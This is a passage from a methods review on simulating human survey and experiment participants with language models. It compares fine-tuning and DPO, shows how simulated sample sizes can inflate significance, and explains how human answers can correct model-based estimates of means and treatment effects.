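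Zhang and colleagues also read the model's reasoning and found that when it used uncertainty as a reason to repeat the same order every round, its answers tended to be further from the human distribution. People change their orders in response to the last round's result, often unwisely, and this adds variation that careful reasoning removes.

Reasoning helped the untrained small models that Kolluri and colleagues tested considerably, lowering the Wasserstein distance from 0.219 to 0.174 for Llama 3 and from 0.205 to 0.166 for Qwen2.5. For GPT-4o, the distance fell only from 0.174 to 0.169. *SimBench* found almost no effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score dropped from 40.51 to 39.46 with reasoning, and OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 28.20 to 29.54 at a higher reasoning setting.

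Several differences between the tests could account for this. Kolluri and colleagues' two small models had the most room to improve, because without reasoning they were no closer to the human distributions than a uniform guess. The experiments in operations management have a profit-maximising answer, and reasoning can lead a model towards it and away from what people do. In *SimBench*, the instruction-tuned models stated percentages, so reasoning could not reduce a persona's forecast to a single sampled answer.

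When a model gives a single answer after reasoning, the probability of each answer is

P(answer) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(answer | reasoning)

where the sum runs over every line of reasoning the model might write. The written reasoning usually settles the answer, so most of the variation between repeated answers has to come from differences in the reasoning. Reasoning can therefore widen the answers of a model that would otherwise repeat itself, and narrow those of a model that always reasons in the same way. None of the four tests isolates this mechanism, so it is only a possible explanation.

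Zhang and colleagues deliberately left out models that reason by default. Researchers using those models may have no answers produced without reasoning to compare with, so they should at least check whether the lowest reasoning setting gives a different spread.

### What instruction tuning changes

Some of the missing spread comes from instruction tuning. *SimBench* found that tuning helps on questions where people largely agree and hurts on questions that divide them. Across its 20 datasets, which range from moral dilemmas to economic games, large models did better overall after tuning. Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters scored 13.34 as a base model and 27.61 after tuning. For smaller models, the base version was sometimes better.

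*SimBench* separates two effects of the tuning. Tuning improves the simulation by teaching the model to follow the instruction to simulate a group, but it also makes the model's answers more concentrated, which makes the simulation worse when real answers are spread out.

*SimBench* read token probabilities from the base models but asked the tuned models for percentages, to give each type its best chance. Its comparison of the two types therefore includes the difference between the methods as well as the effect of tuning.

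### Two ways to train on human answers

A researcher with data from earlier experiments can train a model on it. Kolluri and colleagues tried two methods that shift a model's answers in different directions.

**Supervised fine-tuning** shows the model a prompt q, which contains a persona, a condition and a question, together with the answer r that the real person gave. Training adjusts the model to reduce

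loss = −average of log F′(r | q)

where F′(r | q) is the probability that the model gives to the real answer. Each example raises the probability of the answer that the person gave and lowers the others.

The ten men aged 42, for example, have identical prompts but different answers, so the loss is lowest when the model gives 0, 1 and 2 their true shares of 50%, 20% and 30%. The loss is then 1.03, compared with 1.10 for equal probabilities and 2.31 if the model put 98% on the most common answer and 1% on each of the others. This loss is the logarithmic score, a strictly proper scoring rule, so the model does best by reproducing the human distribution.

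**Direct preference optimisation**, or DPO, trains on pairs of answers. Kolluri and colleagues took a participant's real answer, r₊, and the different answer of another randomly chosen person to the same question under the same condition, r₋. They then trained the model to prefer r₊ for the first person's persona. The loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(β × [log(F′(r₊) / F(r₊)) − log(F′(r₋) / F(r₋))])

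F is a frozen copy of the model from before training, β is a constant that the researcher sets, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The part in square brackets measures how much more training has raised the probability of the real answer than that of the other person's answer. The loss falls as this difference grows.

Suppose that, among the pairs for some persona that set answer 5 against answer 4, the training data prefer 5 in a share w of cases. The loss is lowest when

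F′(5) / F′(4) = F(5) / F(4) × (w / (1 − w))^(1/β)

With w at 60% and β at 0.1, a common value, the last factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that started at 50% for each answer would end up at about 98% and 2%. Supervised fine-tuning on people who chose 5 and 4 in a ratio of 60 to 40 would bring it to 60% and 40%. In practice, training stops before it reaches these values, but DPO still turns a modest preference into a confident guess. DPO therefore suits tests of individual accuracy, which reward a single good guess, while supervised fine-tuning suits tests that compare distributions.

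### Results on new experiments

The 210 experiments in SocSci210 come from a public archive of studies on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 400,491 participants in all. Kolluri and colleagues trained on 170 of the experiments and tested on the other 40. These are their preprint's results for Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters:

| Version | Accuracy | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
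| Untrained | 72.9% | 0.205 |
| Untrained, with five real answers to a similar question | 71.9% | 0.196 |
| Untrained, reasoning first | 72.7% | 0.166 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.5% | 0.151 |
| Supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning | 67.6% | 0.164 |
| DPO | 74.0% | 0.181 |

As their losses would suggest, supervised fine-tuning gave the smallest distance, at the usual cost in individual accuracy, and DPO gave the highest accuracy.

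The reasoning prompt alone produced 72% of the improvement in distance, with almost no loss of accuracy. GPT-4o, when given five real answers to a similar question, reached a distance of 0.161 and an accuracy of 73.2%. Training was still better than either, but a researcher without the equipment or data to train a model can come fairly close with a prompt.

Kolluri and colleagues also trained Qwen to write a rationale before each answer. To make the training rationales, they showed GPT-4o-mini each human answer and had it write an explanation. Qwen did worse on new experiments with this training than when trained on the answers alone. Because GPT-4o-mini was shown the answer first, its rationales may have taught Qwen how to make an answer sound sensible, which doesn't help to predict it.

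### New conditions, new outcomes and new people

Researchers often have data from a study and want to predict the results of another version of it. Kolluri and colleagues therefore trained Llama 3 on three-quarters of the conditions in each study and tested it on the rest, and they did the same with outcomes.

| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | New conditions: accuracy | New conditions: distance | New outcomes: accuracy | New outcomes: distance |
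|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 71.0% | 0.219 | 71.7% | 0.224 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 74.2% | 0.077 | 71.7% | 0.125 |
| With written reasoning | 71.9% | 0.063 | 69.9% | 0.114 |
| DPO | 71.2% | 0.208 | 72.6% | 0.225 |

The gains are much larger than on new experiments, particularly for new conditions. Kolluri and colleagues think language models may correctly predict how a change in the text affects people but get people's baseline answers to the question wrong. Training on other conditions would then correct that baseline.

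Kolluri and colleagues' test cannot rule out a simpler explanation, which is that their models learned only the usual distribution of answers to each question. Most treatments have small effects, so people's answers to a question are nearly the same under every condition. A model that had learned only the usual distribution would therefore score well on a new condition while predicting that the new text has no effect, just as the pooled baseline does. Kolluri and colleagues compared their models with a uniform guess and a resampling floor, but not with a pooled baseline.

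Training on 10% of the participants in the 170 studies raised DPO's accuracy from 71% to 75% for other people in the same studies, and more data added little. But a pilot of that size is informative even without a model. The groups in SocSci210 average about 480 people, so 10% is about 48. If answers were spread evenly over five options, the distribution among those 48 people would typically be only about 0.05 from the whole group's. A trained model has to beat this to be useful for questions already asked in the pilot.

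Training also reduced the distance between simulated and human answers within demographic groups, by an average of 28.5% for Llama 3. The gap between the best-simulated and worst-simulated groups fell by 10.6%, which Kolluri and colleagues describe as a reduction in bias. Because the average distance fell by more, the gap grew by about a quarter relative to that distance.

### A wider spread around the wrong average

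Ahn and colleagues compared two other models before and after training on human answers, and the results were less encouraging. Peng and colleagues had trained one, GPT-4.1, on participants' answers in Twin-2K-500 and then had it predict the answers in the Megastudy, whose questions were new to it. Toubia and colleagues had trained the other, GPT-4.1-mini, on answers from 500 people in Twin-2K-500.

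| | GPT-4.1, Megastudy | | GPT-4.1-mini, Twin-2K-500 | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | Before | After | Before | After |
| Correlation of simulated and human item means | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Average error in item means (100-point scale) | 8.6 | 20.3 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| Person-by-item signal recovered (percentage points) | 4.31 | 1.71 | 5.67 | 0.52 |

Training raised GPT-4.1's median spread ratio from 0.63 to 0.93, nearly the human level, but it also increased the error in the average answer from about half a point to 1.2 points on a seven-point scale (20.3 points out of 100). Checking only the spread would have missed this. The larger error alone means the trained model's average Wasserstein distance is at least 0.203 on a 0-to-1 scale. The treatment effects could still be right, but Ahn and colleagues did not compare them.

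Training data may explain why Peng and colleagues' results differ from Kolluri and colleagues'. Kolluri and colleagues trained their models on 170 experiments and tested them on 40 more from the same archive, with similar questions and a similar population. Peng and colleagues trained a model on one long questionnaire and tested it on questions from 18 unrelated studies. Researchers who plan to train a model should hold back whole studies that resemble the planned one for testing, and compare the means as well as the spread.

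Ahn and colleagues also tested whether the SocSci210 models could predict differences between individuals in experiments they had not seen. The supervised model's de-meaned R² was 7.57% on the 170 training studies but only 0.73% on the 40 new ones. The DPO model's fell from 3.65% to 1.83%. GPT-4o-mini, which was not trained on any of these studies, scored 1.50% and 1.77%. Training therefore added almost nothing to the models' ability to predict individual differences in new experiments. It may still improve the distributions for a plain t-test, but these results give no reason to trust a regression that depends on who gave which answer.

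## Using simulated answers in an analysis

Even if one of these remedies gives a model's answers the right spread under both conditions, a t-test on them can still be misleading, because the researcher decides how many simulated participants to create and all of them come from the same model.

### Choosing the number of participants

If the simulated averages in the headline experiment differ by 0.05 standard deviations, d is 0.05. With n simulated participants in each condition, t = d × √(n/2).

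| Simulated participants per condition | t | p | 95% confidence interval for d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.72 | −0.23 to 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 1.12 | 0.26 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 3.54 | 0.0004 | 0.02 to 0.08 |

The model and the effect are the same in every row. A d of 0.05 becomes significant with about 3,070 simulated participants per condition, and a d of 0.01 with about 77,000. At one cent per answer, the experiment in the last row costs $200.

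In an experiment on people, a larger sample reduces the error due to chance in who takes part and which group they are assigned to. A larger simulated sample reduces only the error due to randomness in the model's answers. The model may still be wrong about people. If the headline has no effect on people, the interval in the last row gives a very precise estimate of the wrong value.

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, treat the number of simulated answers as something to estimate. Using too many makes the confidence intervals so narrow that they often miss the human value, while using too few makes them too wide to be useful. They look for the number at which the intervals contain the human value as often as they should, on average, and interpret it as the count of real people the model can stand in for. This number differed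 between models and subject areas.

A record of earlier experiments is enough to estimate roughly how many human participants a model's simulated answers are worth. Suppose the model's treatment effects in those experiments typically differed from the human ones by 0.2 standard deviations of the human answers. A real experiment with n people per condition typically misses the true effect by √(2/n) standard deviations, which is 0.2 when n is 50. The model's answers are then at most about as informative as those of 50 people per condition, however many it generates. This assumes that the new experiment resembles the earlier ones.

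### Many answers from one model

A t-test also assumes that each answer is independent evidence about the population. Unlike answers from ten thousand different people, ten thousand answers from one model share the same training, tuning and prompt wording, so they also share the model's mistakes. Lin compares this to a reading experiment in which one person reads 40 sentences, which gives 40 observations but only one reader.

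To see how much this can matter, suppose a researcher tries ten wordings of the prompt, with 1,000 simulated participants per condition for each. The ten values of d average 0.05, and their standard deviation is 0.2. Treating all 10,000 answers per condition as independent gives the t of 3.54 again. Treating each wording as one observation gives

t = 0.05 / (0.2 / √10) = 0.79

which is inconclusive. With a single wording, the researcher would have had no way to see the problem.

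Cummins found in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) that a handful of analytic decisions was enough to make simulated samples differ substantially. As a benchmark, Cummins used one half of the human data to predict the correlations in the other half. Simulated samples often matched this benchmark, but the settings that most often beat it used little or no demographic information, even though the method relies on personas.

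Lin suggests averaging the answers within each independent unit, such as a session or a wording, and analysing the averages. A multilevel model, which estimates the variation between units directly, keeps more of the data but needs around 20 language models to generalise across them. Lin recommends treating results from fewer than five language models as a description of those models. Lin also advises researchers to settle the prompt, the model version, the temperature and a stopping rule in advance, such as stopping when the confidence interval for the average narrows to ±0.2 on a five-point scale. A fixed rule prevents a researcher from adding answers until p falls below 0.05, but it doesn't correct the language model's errors.

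### Repairing the simulation or correcting the estimate

Researchers need to justify drawing conclusions about people from a model's answers, and Hullman and colleagues contrast two ways to do so. Researchers can improve the prompts, settings or training until the model's answers resemble human ones wherever both exist, and then rely on the model where there are no human answers. Or they can collect some human answers in the study itself and use them to correct the estimate, which Hullman and colleagues call statistical calibration.

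Drawing on work by the economist Jens Ludwig and colleagues, Hullman and colleagues set out two strong assumptions under which simulated answers can replace human ones outright. One is that the model did not train on the study's texts or on others from the range to which the researcher wants to generalise. If it did, its success on the test cases overstates its success elsewhere. The assumption is hard to check because developers of the largest commercial models seldom publish their training data.

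The other condition is that replacing the answers leaves the quantities behind the estimate unchanged. For a regression on one variable Z, the error in the coefficient is

Cov(Z, ε) / Var(Z)

where ε is the simulated answer minus the human one. If ε is slightly positive for Republicans and slightly negative for Democrats, its average can be zero while the party coefficient is wrong. High accuracy is no protection. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, yet the 95% confidence intervals from a regression on its labels contained the true value only about 40% of the time. A researcher can check this condition only with human answers to the new question, and somebody who has enough of those no longer needs a replacement.

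Researchers can partly get around the training-data problem by listing every scenario of interest in advance, such as all combinations of stakes and number of players in an economic game, and collecting human answers for a random subset. The model's accuracy on the subset then estimates its accuracy on the whole list, even if it has memorised some scenarios, though the coefficients could still be wrong.

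For these reasons Hullman and colleagues consider repair suitable for exploration. Simulated participants can reveal confusing instructions, or help researchers decide which published findings look fragile enough to repeat with people. In her blog post *Validating language models as study participants*, Hullman also suggests that researchers have a model invent datasets with effects of different sizes and patterns, so that they can see what their design would miss.

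Simulations are a weak way to screen hypotheses. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 candidate hypotheses are true. The models that Cui and colleagues tested reproduced at most 81% of real main effects and produced significant effects in at least 68% of the experiments where people showed none. At those rates, 81 true hypotheses and 612 false ones would pass the screen, so about 12% of those that passed would be true, compared with 10% of the original candidates. Ranking candidates by the size of the simulated effect in scale points should work better, although Hullman and colleagues expect the ranking to be coarser than it looks. In one test they cite, simulations got the direction right for 10 of 12 effects, and the two they got wrong were among the smaller ones.

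Calibration suits confirmatory studies, in which a researcher tests a hypothesis stated in advance. It doesn't require an accurate model, but it assumes that the people who answered and those with only predicted answers come from the same population, and that the model never had access to the participants' answers. If the participants are, say, psychology students and the target population is all adults, the researcher also has to weight the sample, and the result then depends on how good the weights are.

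### Correcting an average with human answers

The simplest correction starts with the average worry of people who read the headline. Suppose n participants have read it and answered. A model has also predicted an answer f(X) from each participant's persona X, and has made the same kind of prediction for N further people who took no part. The rectified estimate is

estimated mean = (1/N) × Σ f(X) over the N others + (1/n) × Σ [Y − f(X)] over the n participants

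where Y is a participant's real answer. The first term is the average prediction for many people, and the second is the average error of the predictions, measured where the truth is known.

Suppose the model predicts an average of 5.00 for 10,000 people. For the 100 participants it predicts 5.08, but their real average is 4.35. The average error is 4.35 − 5.08 = −0.73, so the estimate is 5.00 − 0.73 = 4.27. This correction cancels out the model's large overestimate. The estimate is slightly below the participants' own average of 4.35 because the model's predictions suggest that they are a little more worried than people in general (5.08 against 5.00).

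The expected value shows why a bad model does not bias the result. Both groups come from the same population, so the average prediction has the same expected value, E[f], in each:

E[f] + E[Y] − E[f] = E[Y]

The correction works even if the predictions are too high, too low or too similar to one another. If a model predicts 4 for everybody, the corrected estimate is 4 + (4.35 − 4) = 4.35, which is the participants' own average. The predictions neither improve nor worsen the estimate in this case.

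### What a prediction is worth

The benefit, if there is one, is a smaller standard error. When N is very large, the average prediction is almost free of noise, and the variance of the estimate is Var(Y − f) / n. Relative to using the human answers alone, the variance is multiplied by

1 + k² − 2ρk

where k is the spread ratio of the predictions and ρ is their correlation with people's actual answers under that condition. The correction therefore helps only if k is less than 2ρ. A model with a realistic spread (k = 1) needs a correlation above 0.5, and with a correlation of 0.21 it would raise the variance by 58%.

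Multiplying every prediction by a constant λ before using it avoids this. The best value is λ = ρ / k, and the factor becomes

1 − ρ²

so the estimate is as precise as one from n / (1 − ρ²) participants. The spread of the predictions has dropped out, and so has their average error. Only the correlation with individual answers is left. Predicting individuals, which made no difference to a plain t-test on simulated answers, decides everything here.

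The first five rows of the table use the squared correlations (de-meaned R²) that Ahn and colleagues measured, as a rough guide to what to expect.

| Source of the predictions | Squared correlation | Equivalent gain in human participants |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained Qwen2.5, SocSci210 | 1.83% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4.1, Megastudy | 4.44% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, Twin-2K-500 | 5.28% | 5.6% |
| GPT-3, election survey | 10.77% | 12.1% |
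| Ridge regression, Twin-2K-500 | 15.35% | 18.1% |
| A hypothetical better predictor | 50% | 100% |

With GPT-4.1's R² of 4.4%, a study of 1,000 people becomes at most as precise as one of about 1,046, even with unlimited predictions. With an R² of 50%, it would become as precise as one of 2,000. These R² figures pool many questions, so the correlation for a particular outcome could be much higher or lower.

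The formula also shows that, beyond a certain point, adding simulated participants barely improves the estimate. If 100 people's answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, their average has a standard error of 0.150. A million predictions whose squared correlation with those answers is 4.4% would reduce it to 0.147, and another million would leave it at 0.147.

When simulated answers will be corrected with human data, predicting each persona's average answer works better than simulating realistic individual answers. In the earlier example where personas account for a quarter of the variance, a model that always gave each persona's average answer had a de-meaned R² of 25%, which adds as much precision as 33% more participants. A perfect simulation had an R² of only 6%, equivalent to 7% more participants, but averaging 20 of its draws for each persona raises the gain to 28%. A researcher who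 plans to correct with human data should therefore ask the model for one best guess per person or average many answers, though either approach would invalidate a t-test on the simulated answers themselves.

Gains in practice have been about as large as the formula suggests. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Broska and colleagues, who added 100,000 predicted decisions in moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions. In another study, which used 100 human answers from each of two large surveys, the gain was up to 14%. Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher with enough human data to measure the model's error would be just as happy using that data alone.

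The same correction works for any average. To study polarisation, a researcher can code each real answer as 1 if it is 6 or higher and 0 otherwise, have the model predict the probability of an answer of 6 or higher, and correct the share of these answers. The same method works for shares at the other end of the scale. Regression coefficients need a more general formula based on the same principle.

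### Predictions in a randomised experiment

For a treatment effect, a researcher can correct the average under each condition and subtract one from the other. Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*, show that an ordinary regression does nearly the same job:

answer = a + b × T + c × prediction + residual

T is 1 for people in the treatment group, b is the treatment effect, and c is the coefficient on the prediction. Random assignment makes the average prediction equal in both groups except for chance, so adding the prediction only removes the part of the difference in outcomes that comes from a chance imbalance between the groups. If the predictions are useless, c is close to zero and the estimate of b is close to the plain difference between the group means. No extra simulated people are necessary.

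Arbour and colleagues examined this with GPT-5.4, which preceded OpenAI's GPT-6 series. Two experiments with 600 people each had tested whether presenting a choice as opt-in or opt-out changes how many people choose organ donation or green energy. The model received each participant's full survey record, about 127,000 characters, and predicted their choice under both versions. Effects are in percentage points, and changes in variance are relative to the human answers alone.

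| Method | Organ donation: effect | Organ donation: variance | Green energy: effect | Green energy: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers alone | 4.4 | | 24.7 | |
| Model supplies each person's missing answer | −27.8 | −49% | −19.6 | −13% |
| Correction with λ = 1 | 7.2 | +36% | 26.9 | +8% |
| Prediction added to the regression | 4.4 | −2% | 24.7 | −14% |
| Both predictions and 27 survey scales added | 4.4 | −5% | 24.7 | −16% |

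The second row uses the model's prediction in place of the answer each person would have given in the other condition. This estimate had the smallest variance for organ donation but the wrong sign in both experiments. Applying the correction at full strength raised the variance because the correlations between predicted and real choices were about 0.13 and 0.37, both below 0.5.

Adding the prediction to the regression was safe in both cases, but the gain depended on the topic. The 14% reduction in variance for green energy was equivalent to having about 16% more participants. For organ donation, the gain was about 2%. Ridge regression on ten of the survey scales did as well as the language model for green energy (correlation 0.38) and better for organ donation (0.20).

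In a test on 5,000 users of an online platform, a language model's predictions reduced the variance by 1.3%, while data on each user's behavior before the experiment reduced it by 15.5%. Arbour and colleagues still recommend routinely adding predictions, because they cost little and cannot do much harm. They warn that this no longer holds if a researcher keeps changing the prompt until the result is significant, so the prompt and the regression have to be fixed beforehand. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?*, by Ruan, Ma and colleagues (2025), reaches a similar conclusion using a more elaborate correction that gives valid results even when the predictions are biased.

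**Adding people who never took part.** Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, study randomised experiments in which only some of the people give real answers but the model makes predictions for everyone. They derive estimators that are unbiased for the average treatment effect even in small samples, and compare when each one helps. One takes advantage of something that is impossible with people, which is to put the same persona through both conditions at once:

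effect = average of (S₁ − S₀) over the extra personas + average of (Y − S₁) in the treatment group − average of (Y − S₀) in the control group

S₁ and S₀ are the predictions for one person with and without the treatment, which here is a headline. A persona predicted to worry a lot without the headline is usually predicted to worry a lot with it too. The difference S₁ − S₀ therefore varies much less than either prediction, so fewer extra personas are needed.

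*Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* works through an example with a $5,000 budget, in which each human answer costs $5 and each prediction costs one cent. The best plan is to recruit 970 people and make two predictions for each of 7,500 extra personas. This gives a standard error of 0.0431, compared with 0.0595 for spending the whole budget on 1,000 people. The plan is as precise as a study of about 1,900 people without predictions.

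The example uses invented data, where the predictions correlate with the answers at about 0.77 in one condition and 0.64 in the other. If the squared correlation were 4.4% instead, the same plan would be equivalent to a plain study of at most about 1,015 people, a gain of 15 participants. Even that assumes that a prompt as long as the one Arbour and colleagues used still costs a cent. Van Loon and Kanopka suggest running a small pilot to measure the correlation before deciding how to split the money. As a rule of thumb, they say a correlation above 0.3 brings a modest improvement and one above 0.7 a large one.

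### Training a correction on repeated answers

The gain depends on the correlation, so the way to increase the gain is to improve the predictions. Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, leave the language model unchanged and train a separate, much smaller model to turn its answers into better predictions. Earlier corrections of this kind used one simulated answer per person. Jiang and Liu use several, because disagreement among them may be informative. To predict one person's answer, they collect answers from eight language models. To predict the average answer to a question, they collect GPT-4o's answers for 50 personas.

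The scores below are accuracies, where 100 is a perfect prediction. The middle column gives the scores of the same small model trained only on human answers.

| What is predicted | GPT-4o, uncorrected | Trained without simulated answers | Trained with all simulated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer, Twin-2K-500 | 86.3 | 87.4 | 93.3 |
| Average answer, American opinion polls | 84.5 | 88.3 | 92.4 |
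| One person's answer, Twin-2K-500 | 76.4 | 81.8 | 84.5 |
| One person's answer, American opinion polls | 77.7 | 82.9 | 84.3 |

Most of the improvement in predicting individuals' answers came from the human training data. Jiang and Liu split the answers at random, so the small model, much like the item-mean baseline, had usually seen other people's answers to the same question. Simulated answers added only 1.4 to 2.7 points. They helped more in predicting average answers, where the test questions were new, but the Twin-2K-500 test covers only about 21 questions.

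The corrected answers are still a poor basis for a t-test. Training minimises squared error, so the predictions tend to vary too little. On four seven-point questions that Jiang and Liu show in detail, the Wasserstein distance from the human answers was 0.52 to 0.95 scale points. Using all the simulated answers was only slightly better than using their average, which gave 0.65 to 1.04.

Jiang and Liu aim to predict answers and leave valid confidence intervals to methods such as rectification. Their approach works well with rectification, which needs predictions that correlate with human answers. The researcher must use different participants to train the correction and to measure its error, because a model's errors are smaller on its training data than on new data. Researchers commonly split the participants in half, train on each half, measure the error on the other, and average the two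 estimates.

### What each use needs

For each use, the table lists how simulated answers must match human answers and a check that a researcher could run with human data from a pilot or from earlier studies of the same kind.

| Use | What the simulated answers must match | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking treatments | The order of the treatment effects in scale points | Correlation between simulated and human effects across treatments of the same kind, with several prompt wordings |
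| Planning sample size | The treatment effect and the spread, each on its own | Compare both with a human pilot; use the human spread in the formula, and shrink the effect by the slope found in earlier studies |
| Estimating effect size | The difference between the condition means | Error in scale points, compared with a prediction of no effect, on studies the model cannot have read |
| Studying polarisation | The spread and shape under each condition | Spread ratio and Wasserstein distance for each condition, next to the resampling floor and the pooled baseline |
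| Regressions on traits | How answers relate to the traits, and the spread within groups | The planned regression on both sets of answers, coefficient by coefficient |
| Adding to human data | Individual answers, though only their correlation with the predictions | Squared correlation ρ² within each condition of a pilot; the gain is at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) |
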